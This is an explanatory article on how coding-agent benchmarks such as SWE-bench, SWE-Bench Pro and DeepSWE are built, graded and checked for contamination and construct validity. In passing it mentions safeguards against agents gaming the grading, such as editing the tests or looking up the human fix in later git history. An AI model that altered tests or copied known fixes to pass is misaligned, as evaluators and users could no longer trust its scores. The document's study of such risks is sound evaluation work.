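# Evaluating coding agents in real repositories, and what it means for them to behave like human developers

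## What a coding agent is and how one is scored

A coding agent is a language model running in a loop that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. A person gives it a software project and a request, such as a bug to fix, and the agent works with little or no human help until it has a change to offer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Researchers mostly evaluate coding agents on problems that human developers have already solved in real projects. The agent attempts each problem from scratch, and researchers run the project's own tests to check whether its solution works. The usual way to compare agents is by the share of problems they solve. This score doesn't measure whether the people who run the project would accept the code, or whether the agent worked at all like a human developer.

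Most of the vocabulary comes from ordinary software development. A repository is the folder that holds a project's code and a record of every past change. This record is called the git history, after the program that keeps it, and each saved change is a commit. Many open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and copy, keep their repositories on the website GitHub. An issue is a written bug report or feature request in the project's tracker. A developer who wants to resolve the issue writes a patch, which is text that marks which lines of code to add and which to delete. The developer then opens a pull request, which proposes the patch to the project. A maintainer, a developer with the authority to accept changes, reviews the proposal and may merge it into the code.

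A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one part of a program and compares the result with an expected value. Large projects have thousands of unit tests, and a continuous integration service runs them whenever someone proposes a change, so that maintainers find out early if it breaks something. A container is an isolated software environment with fixed versions of the code and every library it needs. Evaluators run agents in containers so that each attempt starts from the same state.

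### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the harness (many papers say "scaffold"), supplies the tools, the prompt and the limits, and carries out the commands that the model writes. An attempt at a bug usually goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the text of the issue and a list of tools, such as a shell for running commands and an editor for changing files.
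2. The model searches the repository for the functions or error messages that the issue mentions, and opens the files that look relevant.
3. It runs a command, often a short script that reproduces the bug, and reads the output.
4. It edits the code.
5. It runs some of the project's existing tests, and goes back to reading or editing if they fail.
6. It submits. The harness saves the difference between the edited files and the originals as the agent's patch.

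At each step, the model writes a tool call. The harness runs it in the container and adds the output to the conversation, and the model reads the whole conversation again before its next action. The full record of actions and outputs is called the trajectory.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on new models, describes a simple version of this loop in its documentation, *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI gives the model a shell and two file-editing tools, and lets it take one action per turn. The container has no network access, and Epoch AI deletes all git history later than the issue because it contains the human fix. The model is instructed in the prompt not to modify the tests, because the project's own tests will grade the result. An agent that renames a method and updates the tests to match may write sensible code and still fail.

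Long attempts are expensive because the model re-reads the conversation at every turn. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If each turn adds about *k* tokens, over *n* turns the model reads *k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. At 2,000 tokens a turn, it reads about 10 million tokens over a hundred turns. Most of this is repeated text, which the model's provider can store and reuse cheaply, so Epoch AI sets separate limits of 20 million tokens for stored text and 2 million for everything else. A model that exceeds either limit has to submit its work as it stands. Epoch AI has seen this happen only in unusual cases, such as a model stuck repeating itself.

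Harnesses differ in the tools they offer. SWE-agent, an early one, has a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editor that flags likely mistakes and a command for searching a directory (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). Its successor, mini-swe-agent, offers only a shell. Because the harness can change the score, a result reflects both the model and the harness.

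### The SWE-bench format

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that most later benchmarks copy. A resolved GitHub issue comes with a human fix, and careful developers submit tests with their fixes. An evaluator can therefore roll the repository back to the commit just before the fix, give an agent the issue, and grade its patch with the developer's tests.

To build the benchmark, Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed test files. A script then split each pull request into two patches by file path. Changes to files with "test" or a similar word in the path became the test patch. The remaining changes, which make up the human-written fix, became the reference patch, also called the gold patch.

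Next they ran the tests in the affected test files twice, once without the reference patch and once with it. The two runs sort the tests into the groups that matter for grading:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail before the fix and pass after it. They check whether a patch does what the issue asked.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both times. They check whether a patch has broken something that used to work.

Jimenez and colleagues removed any task that had no fail-to-pass test or would not install or run. They also removed tasks whose logs from the run without the fix contained errors about missing names. Such an error suggests that the tests call a function the fix introduced, and an agent has no fair way to guess the name the developer chose. This left 2,294 tasks.

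Agents spend much of the loop searching because a typical task requires a small change in a large codebase. The issue text averages 195 words and the codebase 438,000 lines, while the reference patch changes about 33 lines in one or two files. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The agent receives only the issue and the rolled-back repository. The evaluator keeps the reference patch, the test patch and the lists of graded tests, so the tests are often called hidden, although many of the pass-to-pass tests are already in the repository and the agent can run them.

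Grading is mechanical. The evaluator takes a clean copy of the old codebase, installs it, applies the test patch, applies the agent's patch, runs the test files and reads off the status of each graded test. If the agent's patch does not apply, it scores zero. A test that is missing from the output counts as a failure. For task *i*, write *F*<sub>*i*</sub> for the set of fail-to-pass tests and *P*<sub>*i*</sub> for the set of pass-to-pass tests. Then

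*r*<sub>*i*</sub> = 1 if the patch applies and every test in *F*<sub>*i*</sub> and *P*<sub>*i*</sub> passes, and *r*<sub>*i*</sub> = 0 otherwise,

and over *N* tasks

resolve rate = 100% × (*r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *r*<sub>*N*</sub>) / *N*.

There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old test scores zero, the same as an empty patch. *N* can also differ between reports. Epoch AI grades on 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. The effect is usually small, but a model that passed all 484 and would have failed the other 16 would score 3.2 percentage points higher than on the full 500.

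Brand and Denain point out that SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the test patch touches, so its pass-to-pass tests can miss damage elsewhere in the code.

### One task from issue to verdict

The task django-11451 is small enough to follow from start to finish. Django is a Python framework for building websites, and 11451 is the number of the pull request that contained the fix. The issue is a ticket in Django's own tracker, *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, in which Augustin reported a problem with the function that checks a visitor's login.

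The function takes a username and a password. If the caller supplies no username, the function looks for one under the field name the site uses instead, such as "email". It then queries the database for that user and checks the password. But a Django site can have several login methods, and sometimes the visitor's credentials are meant for a different one. The username and password can then both be missing (`None` in Python). The function still queries the database, with no username to look up, and then runs the password hasher, a deliberately slow calculation, on the missing password.

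An agent has little searching to do here because the issue title names the class and the function. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints the reference patch, which adds two lines. The comments below stand in for the code around those lines.

```diff
  # above: look for the username under the site's own field name
+ if username is None or password is None:
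+     return
  # below: query the database for that user
```

A fail-to-pass test for this change would call the function with a credential missing and check that it makes no database queries. The old code makes a query, so the test fails. With the two lines in place, the function returns before making a query, so the test passes. The commit message on Django's ticket mentions both the query and the hasher call, so a thorough test would check for both. The pass-to-pass tests would check that ordinary logins still accept the right password and reject the wrong one.

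Suppose an agent reads only the issue's title and checks for a missing username. Its patch prevents the query described in the title, but a call with a username and no password still queries the database. If the fail-to-pass test includes that case, the patch fails and the task scores zero.

A different agent might write the right two lines but put them too high, above the search for the site's own field name. The fail-to-pass test passes, because a call with no credentials returns immediately. But on a site where people log in by email, the username is always missing at that point, so the function now rejects them all. A pass-to-pass test that logs in such a user would catch the mistake. GPT-5.2 made this mistake when OpenAI prompted it to recall the fix from memory, as a check for contamination (whether the model had seen the task in training).

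A patch that puts the check in the right place passes both groups of tests, so the task counts as resolved in the resolve rate. The agent's code doesn't have to match the developer's, because any patch that gives the same results on the graded tests gets the same score.

### From SWE-bench to SWE-Bench Pro V2

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as valid if all solutions that do what the instruction says pass and all others fail. Tests that a developer wrote for one particular fix often don't meet this standard, and much of the history of these benchmarks consists of attempts to get closer to it.

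SWE-bench came out in October 2023. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45. It ran without an agent loop. Jimenez and colleagues selected files with a keyword search, pasted them into the prompt and had the model write the patch in a single reply.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 because some correct fixes failed the original tests and many issue texts left the required behaviour unclear. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

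SWE-Bench Pro replaced SWE-bench Verified as the harder test in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) were worried about contamination, and they found Verified too easy because 161 of its 500 tasks needed a change of only one or two lines. Pro's 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories, and the reference patches average 107 lines across about four files. Each task also has a written list of requirements and, where the tests depend on particular class or function names, an interface description that includes those names. The best model at the time resolved 43.6% of the 731 public tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended Pro.

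About five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation, estimating that around 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. By then, scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

DeepSWE (2026), from the company Datacurve, avoids the problem of borrowed tests by not basing its tasks on past fixes. Its 113 tasks are new, so the projects never merged a human solution that a model could have memorised. According to Epoch AI, the tasks span 91 open-source repositories, and a hand-written program grades each task by the code's observable behaviour. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis has since replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its indices.

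SWE-Bench Pro V2, from October 2026, keeps the older format and replaces the public part of Pro, whose defects accounted for a growing share of strong agents' failures. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and released 642. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, resolves all but four of them (99.4%). Because the full set leaves too few failures to rank the best agents, Dan and colleagues also report scores on the 51 hardest tasks. The systems they tested range from 52.9% to 98.0% on these tasks, but the scores still do not reliably separate the top four.

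## What "behaving like a human developer" can mean

People who read that an agent resolves 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 usually want to know something broader, such as whether it can do a developer's job. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim people draw from it.

### Construct validity

The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure qualities, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. They call the hidden quality a construct and look for several kinds of evidence that a test measures it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the same checks to language-model benchmarks. Content validity is how fully the tasks cover the important parts of the construct. A benchmark made only of bug fixes has little content validity as a measure of software design. Predictive validity is how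 well the score forecasts something that matters later, such as how many of an agent's patches a project merges.

Two further checks compare scores from different tests. Measures of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with measures of other abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a mathematics benchmark whose scores correlate as strongly with scores on a history quiz as with scores on another mathematics benchmark. It would be hard to argue that such a benchmark measures mathematics in particular.

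A measurement can give the same result every time and still be invalid. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes agents that return the same wrong patch on every run. An evaluator who counted submitted patches would get a stable number that had little to do with whether the agents fixed bugs.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 78.2% defined what they measured, although almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) found the same problem among eight coding benchmarks that Anthropic, Google or OpenAI had used to report on their newest models. Only two stated explicitly which ability they measured, and five reported just a pass rate. Berndt and colleagues argue that anyone who reads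 a pass rate as "software engineering capability" should have evidence that the tasks cover it, but they don't conclude that these benchmarks are invalid.

### Six claims

"Human-like" is an especially loose construct. OpenAI (2025) wrote that it trained the model behind an early version of Codex to produce code that "closely mirrors human style and PR [pull request] preferences", follow instructions precisely and run tests until they pass. That sentence touches on how a patch looks, whether reviewers would like it, whether it works and how the agent produces it. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such components separately. Human-likeness in coding agents has at least six components.

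1. The agent's code works. The evidence is that the patch does what the issue asked and breaks nothing else, which hidden tests check in part. Everyone needs this claim. A buyer also needs to know the cost per solved task, the time to finish and the amount of supervision, as *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) points out.

2. A maintainer would accept the patch. Maintainers have to live with the code, so they also care about its style and how well it fits the project. To test the claim, an evaluator asks maintainers to review patches without telling them who wrote each one. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, did this and found that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the agent patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

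3. The patch resembles the developer's. Researchers compare the text, structure and size of the two patches. Some want to know how agents' code differs from people's. Others are looking for contamination, because a near-copy of a long reference patch suggests that the model saw it in training.

4. The steps resemble a developer's. The evidence comes from comparing trajectories with records of developers at work. Researchers need it to explain why agents succeed or fail, since the resolve rate leaves out how an agent searched, edited and checked its work, as *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) argues. Safety evaluators also read trajectories, to look for steps that a trusted developer would not take.

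5. The agent handles tasks that take a developer a given time. Evaluators time developers on a range of tasks, then find how long the tasks can get before the agent usually fails. METR (2026) calls the result a time horizon. Safety evaluators use it to judge how much work an agent could do unsupervised.

6. The agent responds to feedback as a colleague would. A reviewer comments on the patch, and the evaluator checks whether the revision does what the reviewer asked and leaves everything else alone. Buyers and maintainers need this claim because patches often go through several rounds of review. A SWE-bench score gives no evidence for it, since the agent submits once and never hears back.

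### Resemblance as a goal

An agent can write a good patch that looks nothing like the developer's, so its patch need not closely match the developer's fix, even though that fix is known to work.

Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, studied five agents on SWE-bench Verified. Agentless, AutoCodeRover and MASAI follow a fixed sequence of stages, while SWE-agent and OpenHands let the model choose each step. All five ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, which are models from 2024. Ceka and colleagues took about 1,500 patches that had passed the tests and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, compare each with the developer's patch and sort the pair into one of four groups:

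- identical apart from spacing, layout and comments
- the same structure with different names, values or types
- a similar structure with some statements added, removed or changed
- structurally different.

Two people checked the sorting on 50 of the pairs. Agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Depending on the agent and the model, 43% to 68% of the successful patches were structurally different from the developer's, and 6.5% to 27.1% were identical. The patches matched the developer's less closely as tasks got harder.

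The harness had a large effect on patch size. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, patches averaged 22 lines in Agentless and 474 in OpenHands, compared with 39 for the developers. These averages include failed patches. OpenHands also added about four new files per patch, while developers almost never added any. In one task from astropy, an astronomy library, the developer's fix took 7 lines and an agent's took 53. Much of the agent's code was fallback logic for cases that the developer's version handled by restoring Python's default behaviour.

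The percentages are out of date, and current agents may write quite different patches. Ceka and colleagues also had only one developer's fix for each task. Two developers working separately on the same issue might produce structurally different patches too, so the study can't show that agents differ from developers more than developers differ from each other. A patch counted as successful if it passed the benchmark's tests, so some of the unusual ones are probably wrong. But only some of them need to be right to show that a patch can be correct without resembling the developer's.

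Acting like a developer is also not enough for a pass to show ability. A developer who finds that someone has already fixed a bug in a newer version of the code will usually copy the fix, and should. If an agent does the same during a benchmark, its patch may match the reference patch exactly, but the pass doesn't show whether it could have solved the problem itself. Epoch AI therefore deletes the later git history before a run.

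### The case against current benchmarks

Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that coding benchmarks are misaligned with agentic software engineering. They work at Tessl, a vendor in the coding-agent market, and have built their own agent system, so they have a stake in how people evaluate such systems. They make three complaints.

Benchmarks report the whole system's performance as the model's. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 79.8% in another harness, ForgeCode. Successive generations of models can differ by about as much. Gorinova and colleagues want every submission to state the versions of the harness, environment and dataset, and to include at least one comparison in which something other than the model changes.

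Gorinova and colleagues also object to tests that come from a single developer's fix, because the tests carry over that developer's choices, such as which functions exist and what arguments they take. Such tests are fair only if the task description leaves the agent no real choice, but actual requests often leave the design to the developer. They propose tests that accept several designs, along with checks on the design itself, such as whether new code reuses what the project already has.

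The third complaint, which matters most to people who build harnesses, is that a run can take hours and produce only a single pass or fail. That result doesn't show whether the prompt, the tools or the model caused a failure. Gorinova and colleagues would also test the components separately, much as developers write unit tests alongside tests of the whole program. They write that until benchmarks change, agents will be graded on "how closely they resemble the solution that closed an issue".

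Taken literally, that last statement is wrong about SWE-bench. Ceka and colleagues found hundreds of patches that passed its tests but were structurally different from the developer's.

The best reply to the complaint about harnesses is a measurement of how much they matter. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold*, analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified. If *p* is the chance that a run solves a given task, Bulut's model is

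log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *m* + *h* + *d* − *b*,

where *m* is the effect of the language model, *h* the effect of the harness, *d* anything peculiar to that pair, and *b* the difficulty of the task. The first three add up to the run's ability. The language model's share of the differences in ability is then the variance of *m* divided by the sum of the variances of *m*, *h* and *d*.

To separate *m* from *h*, each model has to run in several harnesses and each harness has to run several models. Most of the public data doesn't meet this condition, since 93 of the 111 models appear in only one harness. In the 35 runs that meet it, the model accounts for 81% of the variance in ability, the harness for 14% and the pairing of the two for 5%. The intervals are wide (54% to 93% for the model, 2% to 39% for the harness). Models and harnesses overlap more in Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the shares are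 88%, 8% and 4%.

Smaller experiments mostly gave similar results. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on SWE-Bench Pro V2. The choice of harness changed the scores of two models by less than 2 percentage points and that of the third, Inkling, by 7.5. METR replaced its own general-purpose harnesses with Claude Code for Claude Opus 4.5 and with Codex for GPT-5, and found no significant change in either model's time horizon.

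These results are compatible with the 22-point spread that Gorinova and colleagues report. On a leaderboard that mixes weak and strong models, the model will account for a large share of the variation, even if harnesses matter a good deal. Bulut's estimate of the variance of *h* on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is 0.22, so a harness one standard deviation above average adds √0.22 ≈ 0.47 to the right-hand side of the equation. On a task that an agent would otherwise solve half the time, this raises the chance of success to about 62%. An advantage of that size could easily reverse the order of two similar models. Bulut advises users to test a model in the harness they will deploy. Cost is another reason to do so. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* cites two harnesses for Claude Opus 4.5 that differed by 5.7 points in score and by a factor of 65 in tokens read.

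Dan and colleagues show that a benchmark with a single reference solution can keep the developer's tests and still be fair. When a test checked behaviour that the instruction left out, they added it to the instruction. They discarded tasks whose tests depended on how the developer happened to write the fix. To check each repair that came out of their audits, they had an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch write a solution from the new text. They kept the repair only if that solution passed.

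This makes the resolve rate better evidence that the code works. It doesn't answer the point about design and may strengthen it, because an instruction that spells out everything the tests check leaves the agent fewer decisions to make. There is little disagreement about the third complaint. Gorinova and colleagues accept that whole-system scores reflect real use, but also ask for component scores.

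### One patch under all six claims

Suppose a shop's software crashes when it exports a customer list that includes someone with no surname. The project already has a function, `display_name()`, that handles missing surnames. The developer who fixed the bug took 20 minutes and changed one line so that the export calls this function. An agent given the same issue writes 15 new lines in the export code to do the same job.

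| Claim | What the evaluator observes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The code works | All the hidden tests pass, and further checks find no errors | Yes |
| A maintainer would accept it | The maintainer asks for changes because the patch duplicates `display_name()` | No |
| The patch resembles the developer's | 15 new lines against one changed line, with a different structure | No |
| The steps resemble a developer's | Like the developer, the agent reproduces the crash, follows the error message to the export code, edits it and runs the tests | Yes |
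| The agent handles 20-minute tasks | It solves this one | Too little evidence, since the claim needs many timed tasks |
| The agent responds to feedback | Told to use `display_name()`, it replaces its 15 lines with the call and changes nothing else | Yes, on this occasion |

After the revision, the maintainer merges the patch, which is now the same as the developer's. The resolve rate is the same either way.

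## Choosing tasks the model has not already seen

A model that was trained on a developer's fix may pass the hidden tests by reproducing it. Such a pass is poor evidence that an agent could fix a bug nobody has solved yet, which is usually what people want to know. This contamination can come from the benchmark's own files, the original pull request, or just a later release of the project, which contains the repaired code. Deleting the later git history stops an agent from looking up the fix during a run, but it can't remove what the model learned in training.

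### Four sources of tasks

Evaluators can mine tasks from public history, keep collecting them from recent issues, take them from private code, or write new ones.

| Source | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public history | Real requests with a fix and tests, and scores for many older models | Models have probably seen the code, and often the fix |
| Recent public issues | Tasks can be newer than the model | Little human checking, and tasks go stale as new models come out |
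| Private code | The fix was never on the public web | Outsiders can't inspect the tasks |
| Newly written tasks | No earlier solution exists, and the writers can choose the kind of work | Writing them is slow, so the sets are small |

Two projects collect recent issues automatically. SWE-rebench, from the cloud company Nebius, started with about 450,000 pull requests. A language model read each project's documentation and wrote installation instructions, and the pipeline kept only tasks with a fail-to-pass test. This produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories. Nebius benchmarks models on a small part of this collection and flags any score that includes issues older than the model. SWE-bench-Live, from Microsoft, began with 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, all based on issues from 2024 or later.

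Automation lowers the quality of the tasks. Nebius trained a model on the human labels from SWE-bench Verified to predict whether a task's tests were fair. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always guessing the more common label.

Agents usually score lower on recent tasks. In 2025, the OpenHands harness with Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified but only 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live with the same settings. Contamination is one possible reason, and another is that engineers had screened Verified, but not SWE-bench-Live, for clear issues and fair tests. Familiarity with the repositories explains little of the gap, since the agent resolved only 22.96% of the 216 SWE-bench-Live tasks from repositories that SWE-bench also uses, against 18.89% of the rest. Most SWE-bench-Live tasks were older than the model, which came out in February 2025. A continuously updated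 benchmark only protects against contamination if the evaluator selects tasks by date.

### OpenAI's contamination test

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did add it in version 4.1, and the release notes describe it. An agent working only from the issue and the old code would have had little reason to choose that name.

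In February 2026 OpenAI published a broader test, in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified. The three were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task and model, the test went as follows:

1. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, reference patch and tests.
2. It questioned the model over 15 turns. It could change the model's instructions, the question and even the opening words of the model's reply, and it adapted its approach to earlier answers.
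3. After each turn, a judge model graded how much new information about the task had come out, on a scale from "none" to "strong".
4. Where the grade was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away too much itself.

OpenAI's researchers then read the strong examples they published. All three models could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the issue for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2's misplaced fix for django-11451 came from this test. Gemini 3 Flash was given only the ID of django-11099 and produced details of the issue and the corrected pattern for valid usernames, with the right line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from astropy-13236 word for word.

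The Claude example is weaker evidence than it looks, because Claude quoted lines that the fix for astropy-13236 deleted. A model could have learned those lines from an older release of astropy without seeing the fix. The Gemini example is stronger evidence because the answer included the new code.

OpenAI didn't publish a count of contaminated tasks. It also left reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, out of the test, and acknowledged that the three models it tested probably differed in capability. The test therefore shows that all three had seen some of the material, but it can't rank them by contamination or show how much contamination raised their scores.

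### What recall proves about a score

A model that can recall a patch has seen the patch or code that contains it, but it might have solved the task without that memory. Suppose a model can recall the fix for a share *c* of the tasks and would have solved a share *q* of those anyway. Recalling whole fixes then adds at most *c*(1 − *q*) to its resolve rate. If *c* is 18% and *q* is 50%, that is at most 9 percentage points. Counting only the patches a model can recall may also understate how much memory helps, since a model that can't recite a patch may still remember which file to edit.

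*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured both recall and its likely effect on scores. To test recall, human experts revealed each SWE-bench Verified issue to the model piece by piece and looked for details in its answers that the prompt hadn't yet supplied. Every model tested showed evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled part of the patch or tests on more than 18%.

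They then disguised the repositories by rewording the issues, renaming the project's own files, classes and functions, reordering definitions, and rewriting code near the bug without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. They still graded the patches with the original tests.

| Model | Original repositories | Disguised repositories | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
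| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The models kept between 75% and 92% of their original scores. Renaming caused most of the drop, lowering scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points in the three models where Chen and colleagues tested it separately. Rewording the issue lowered scores by 2 points at most. Chen and colleagues also broke down the extra steps for two models, which used over 80% of them to explore the repository. On one Django task, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and then submitted the same patch. Much of the advantage seems to come from knowing where things are in the repository.

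Unfamiliar names might also make code harder to work with, even for a model that had never seen it. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026, all newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model resolved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports the memory explanation, but a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which is hard to tell from chance.

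How much a model's familiarity with a repository matters depends on what its score is meant to show. Developers who know Django also use familiar names to navigate its code, and an agent that knows Django well is more useful to them. But its score on Django tasks would overstate how well it could work on a company's private code.

### Licences and private code in SWE-Bench Pro

Deng and colleagues built SWE-Bench Pro with two defences against contamination. They took its public tasks only from projects with copyleft licences, such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to release it under the same terms. They expected the legal risk to keep AI companies from training on this code. They also bought 18 private repositories from startups and made 276 commercial tasks from them. They publish scores on these tasks but not the code.

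The benchmark also has 858 held-out tasks, which Deng and colleagues drew from public repositories but haven't released. If a model does much better on the 731 public tasks than on these, its developer may have tuned it to the public ones.

A licence can discourage training on code but can't prevent it. OpenAI's contamination test found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, but the cases were much rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model produced a complete reference patch word for word. The licences may have helped, but so may the length of the patches, since 107 lines are harder to memorise than two. The public tasks have been online since September 2025, so newer models have had more chances to see them, and SWE-Bench Pro V2 inherits this problem.

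The commercial tasks are better protected, and scores on them were much lower. GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 42.7% and 9.1%. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of company codebases. Contamination of the public tasks could explain part of the gap, but outsiders can't examine the commercial tasks to find out.

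### New tasks in DeepSWE

Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks for projects in TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust. The prompts average 2,158 characters, compared with 4,614 in SWE-Bench Pro, but the reference solutions add more code, averaging 668 lines across 7 files compared with 120 lines across 5. Agents therefore have to make more of the design decisions themselves. The hand-written tests accept any internal names or structure. Datacurve reports far fewer grading errors than in SWE-Bench Pro.

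When DeepSWE came out in May 2026, scores ranged from 70% for GPT-5.5 to 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro. This drop can't all be attributed to contamination, because DeepSWE's tasks are also several times larger.

Datacurve sells training data for coding models, so it benefits when a benchmark exposes weaknesses that more data might fix. Its customers' models could also gain an advantage if the data Datacurve sells resembles DeepSWE, even if it contains none of the 113 tasks.

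DeepSWE has had little outside checking. Epoch AI publishes DeepSWE scores, but it takes them from Datacurve's leaderboard. The most useful audit came from an independent developer, who ran each of the 113 reference solutions against its task's tests within days of the release. Every solution failed at first because the developer's machine lacked a piece of software. After the developer installed it, four still failed, and they failed again when run alone. The developer didn't establish whether the cause was the tasks, unreliable tests or changed software versions. The developer also checked whether one task was original and found no sign of its feature in the project's code, pull requests or issues.

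In June, Datacurve released version 1.1 of DeepSWE, which updated software dependencies and removed some unreliable tests. Datacurve also searched the projects for features similar to its tasks and found none. But the tasks and reference solutions are now public, so models trained after May 2026 may have seen them.

### Work that most benchmarks leave out

All the benchmarks so far keep each task inside one repository. Developers often have to change several together, for example when a library changes its interface and the programs that use it must be updated. CrossSWE, released in 2026, has 171 such tasks from 165 repositories in 13 programming languages. In one, a login service called oauth2-proxy merges several cookies into a single header, which makes logins fail in Higress, a program that manages web traffic. Fixing this requires changes to both programs.

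CrossSWE checked that each repository's fix was necessary. A task with *N* repositories has 2<sup>*N*</sup> combinations of fixed and unfixed code, and CrossSWE ran the tests on all of them. It kept the task only if the tests passed with every fix in place and failed whenever one or more were missing.

GPT-6.1 Sol resolved 58.5% of the tasks. Its rate rose to 64.6% when the two-repository tasks were split so that only one side needed changing. Some increase is expected, because an agent making both changes can fail at either one. If success on one side were independent of success on the other, the agent would get both right about 0.646<sup>2</sup>, or 42%, of the time. The actual rate of 58.5% is much higher, which suggests that an agent that can handle one side can usually handle the other. Still, 44.2% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures came from changes that didn't fit together.

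CrossSWE doesn't solve the contamination problem. Its tasks come from public changes made between January 2025 and September 2026, so models may have seen many of them. It also gives the agent the right repositories, while a developer might have to find out which ones are involved.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) covers other kinds of work with 284 newly written tasks. Agents answer questions about a codebase, write tests, or refactor code, which means improving its structure without changing what it does. The best system tested, GPT-5.4 in Codex, passed 43.5% of the tasks. Because the repositories are public, Raghavendra and colleagues checked for memorisation by comparing agents' test-writing and refactoring patches with the reference solutions, and found no clear evidence of it.

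All of these benchmarks still leave out important parts of a developer's job, such as reviewing a colleague's patch, asking a user to clarify an unclear request, and keeping a service running after release. DeepSWE also has few tasks about refactoring or tracking down bugs, and none in C++ or Java.

### How to choose a source

1. Write down the claim. Include whose code the agent will work on, in which languages, and how large the changes will be.

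2. Choose the source that fits the claim.
   - For a claim about a company's own code, use past issues from its private repositories. If the model runs on someone else's servers, make sure the provider won't train on the code it receives.
   - To compare models on open-source bugs, use recent public issues.
   - For a claim about large features, or about work such as refactoring, use newly written tasks.
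   - To measure progress since 2024, use an older public benchmark, because it has scores for the older models. Add recent tasks to check whether the newest models' gains hold up.

3. Check the dates. For public tasks, keep only those whose fix or reference solution appeared after the release of the newest model in the comparison, and give every model the same tasks. Training data usually ends some months before release, so this rule is stricter than necessary, but it doesn't depend on knowing exactly when the data ends.

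4. Run every reference solution against its tests, and have engineers read a sample of the tasks. This matters most for automatically collected ones.

5. Test for contamination anyway. Ask the model to recall the fixes, and compare its patches with the reference patches. Remove any task whose fix it can recite. If it recites none, it may still know the code, so rerun some tasks with the project's names changed.

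6. Keep some tasks unpublished for the next round of models. Once a task and its solution are public, treat it as public history.

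## Checking that the tests grade patches correctly

The hidden tests can misgrade a patch even on a task that no model has seen. They may fail a patch that does what the task requires (a false rejection) or pass one that is wrong or incomplete (a false acceptance). Many papers call these errors false negatives and false positives. "Wrong" here means that the code behaves incorrectly, not that a maintainer would dislike its style.

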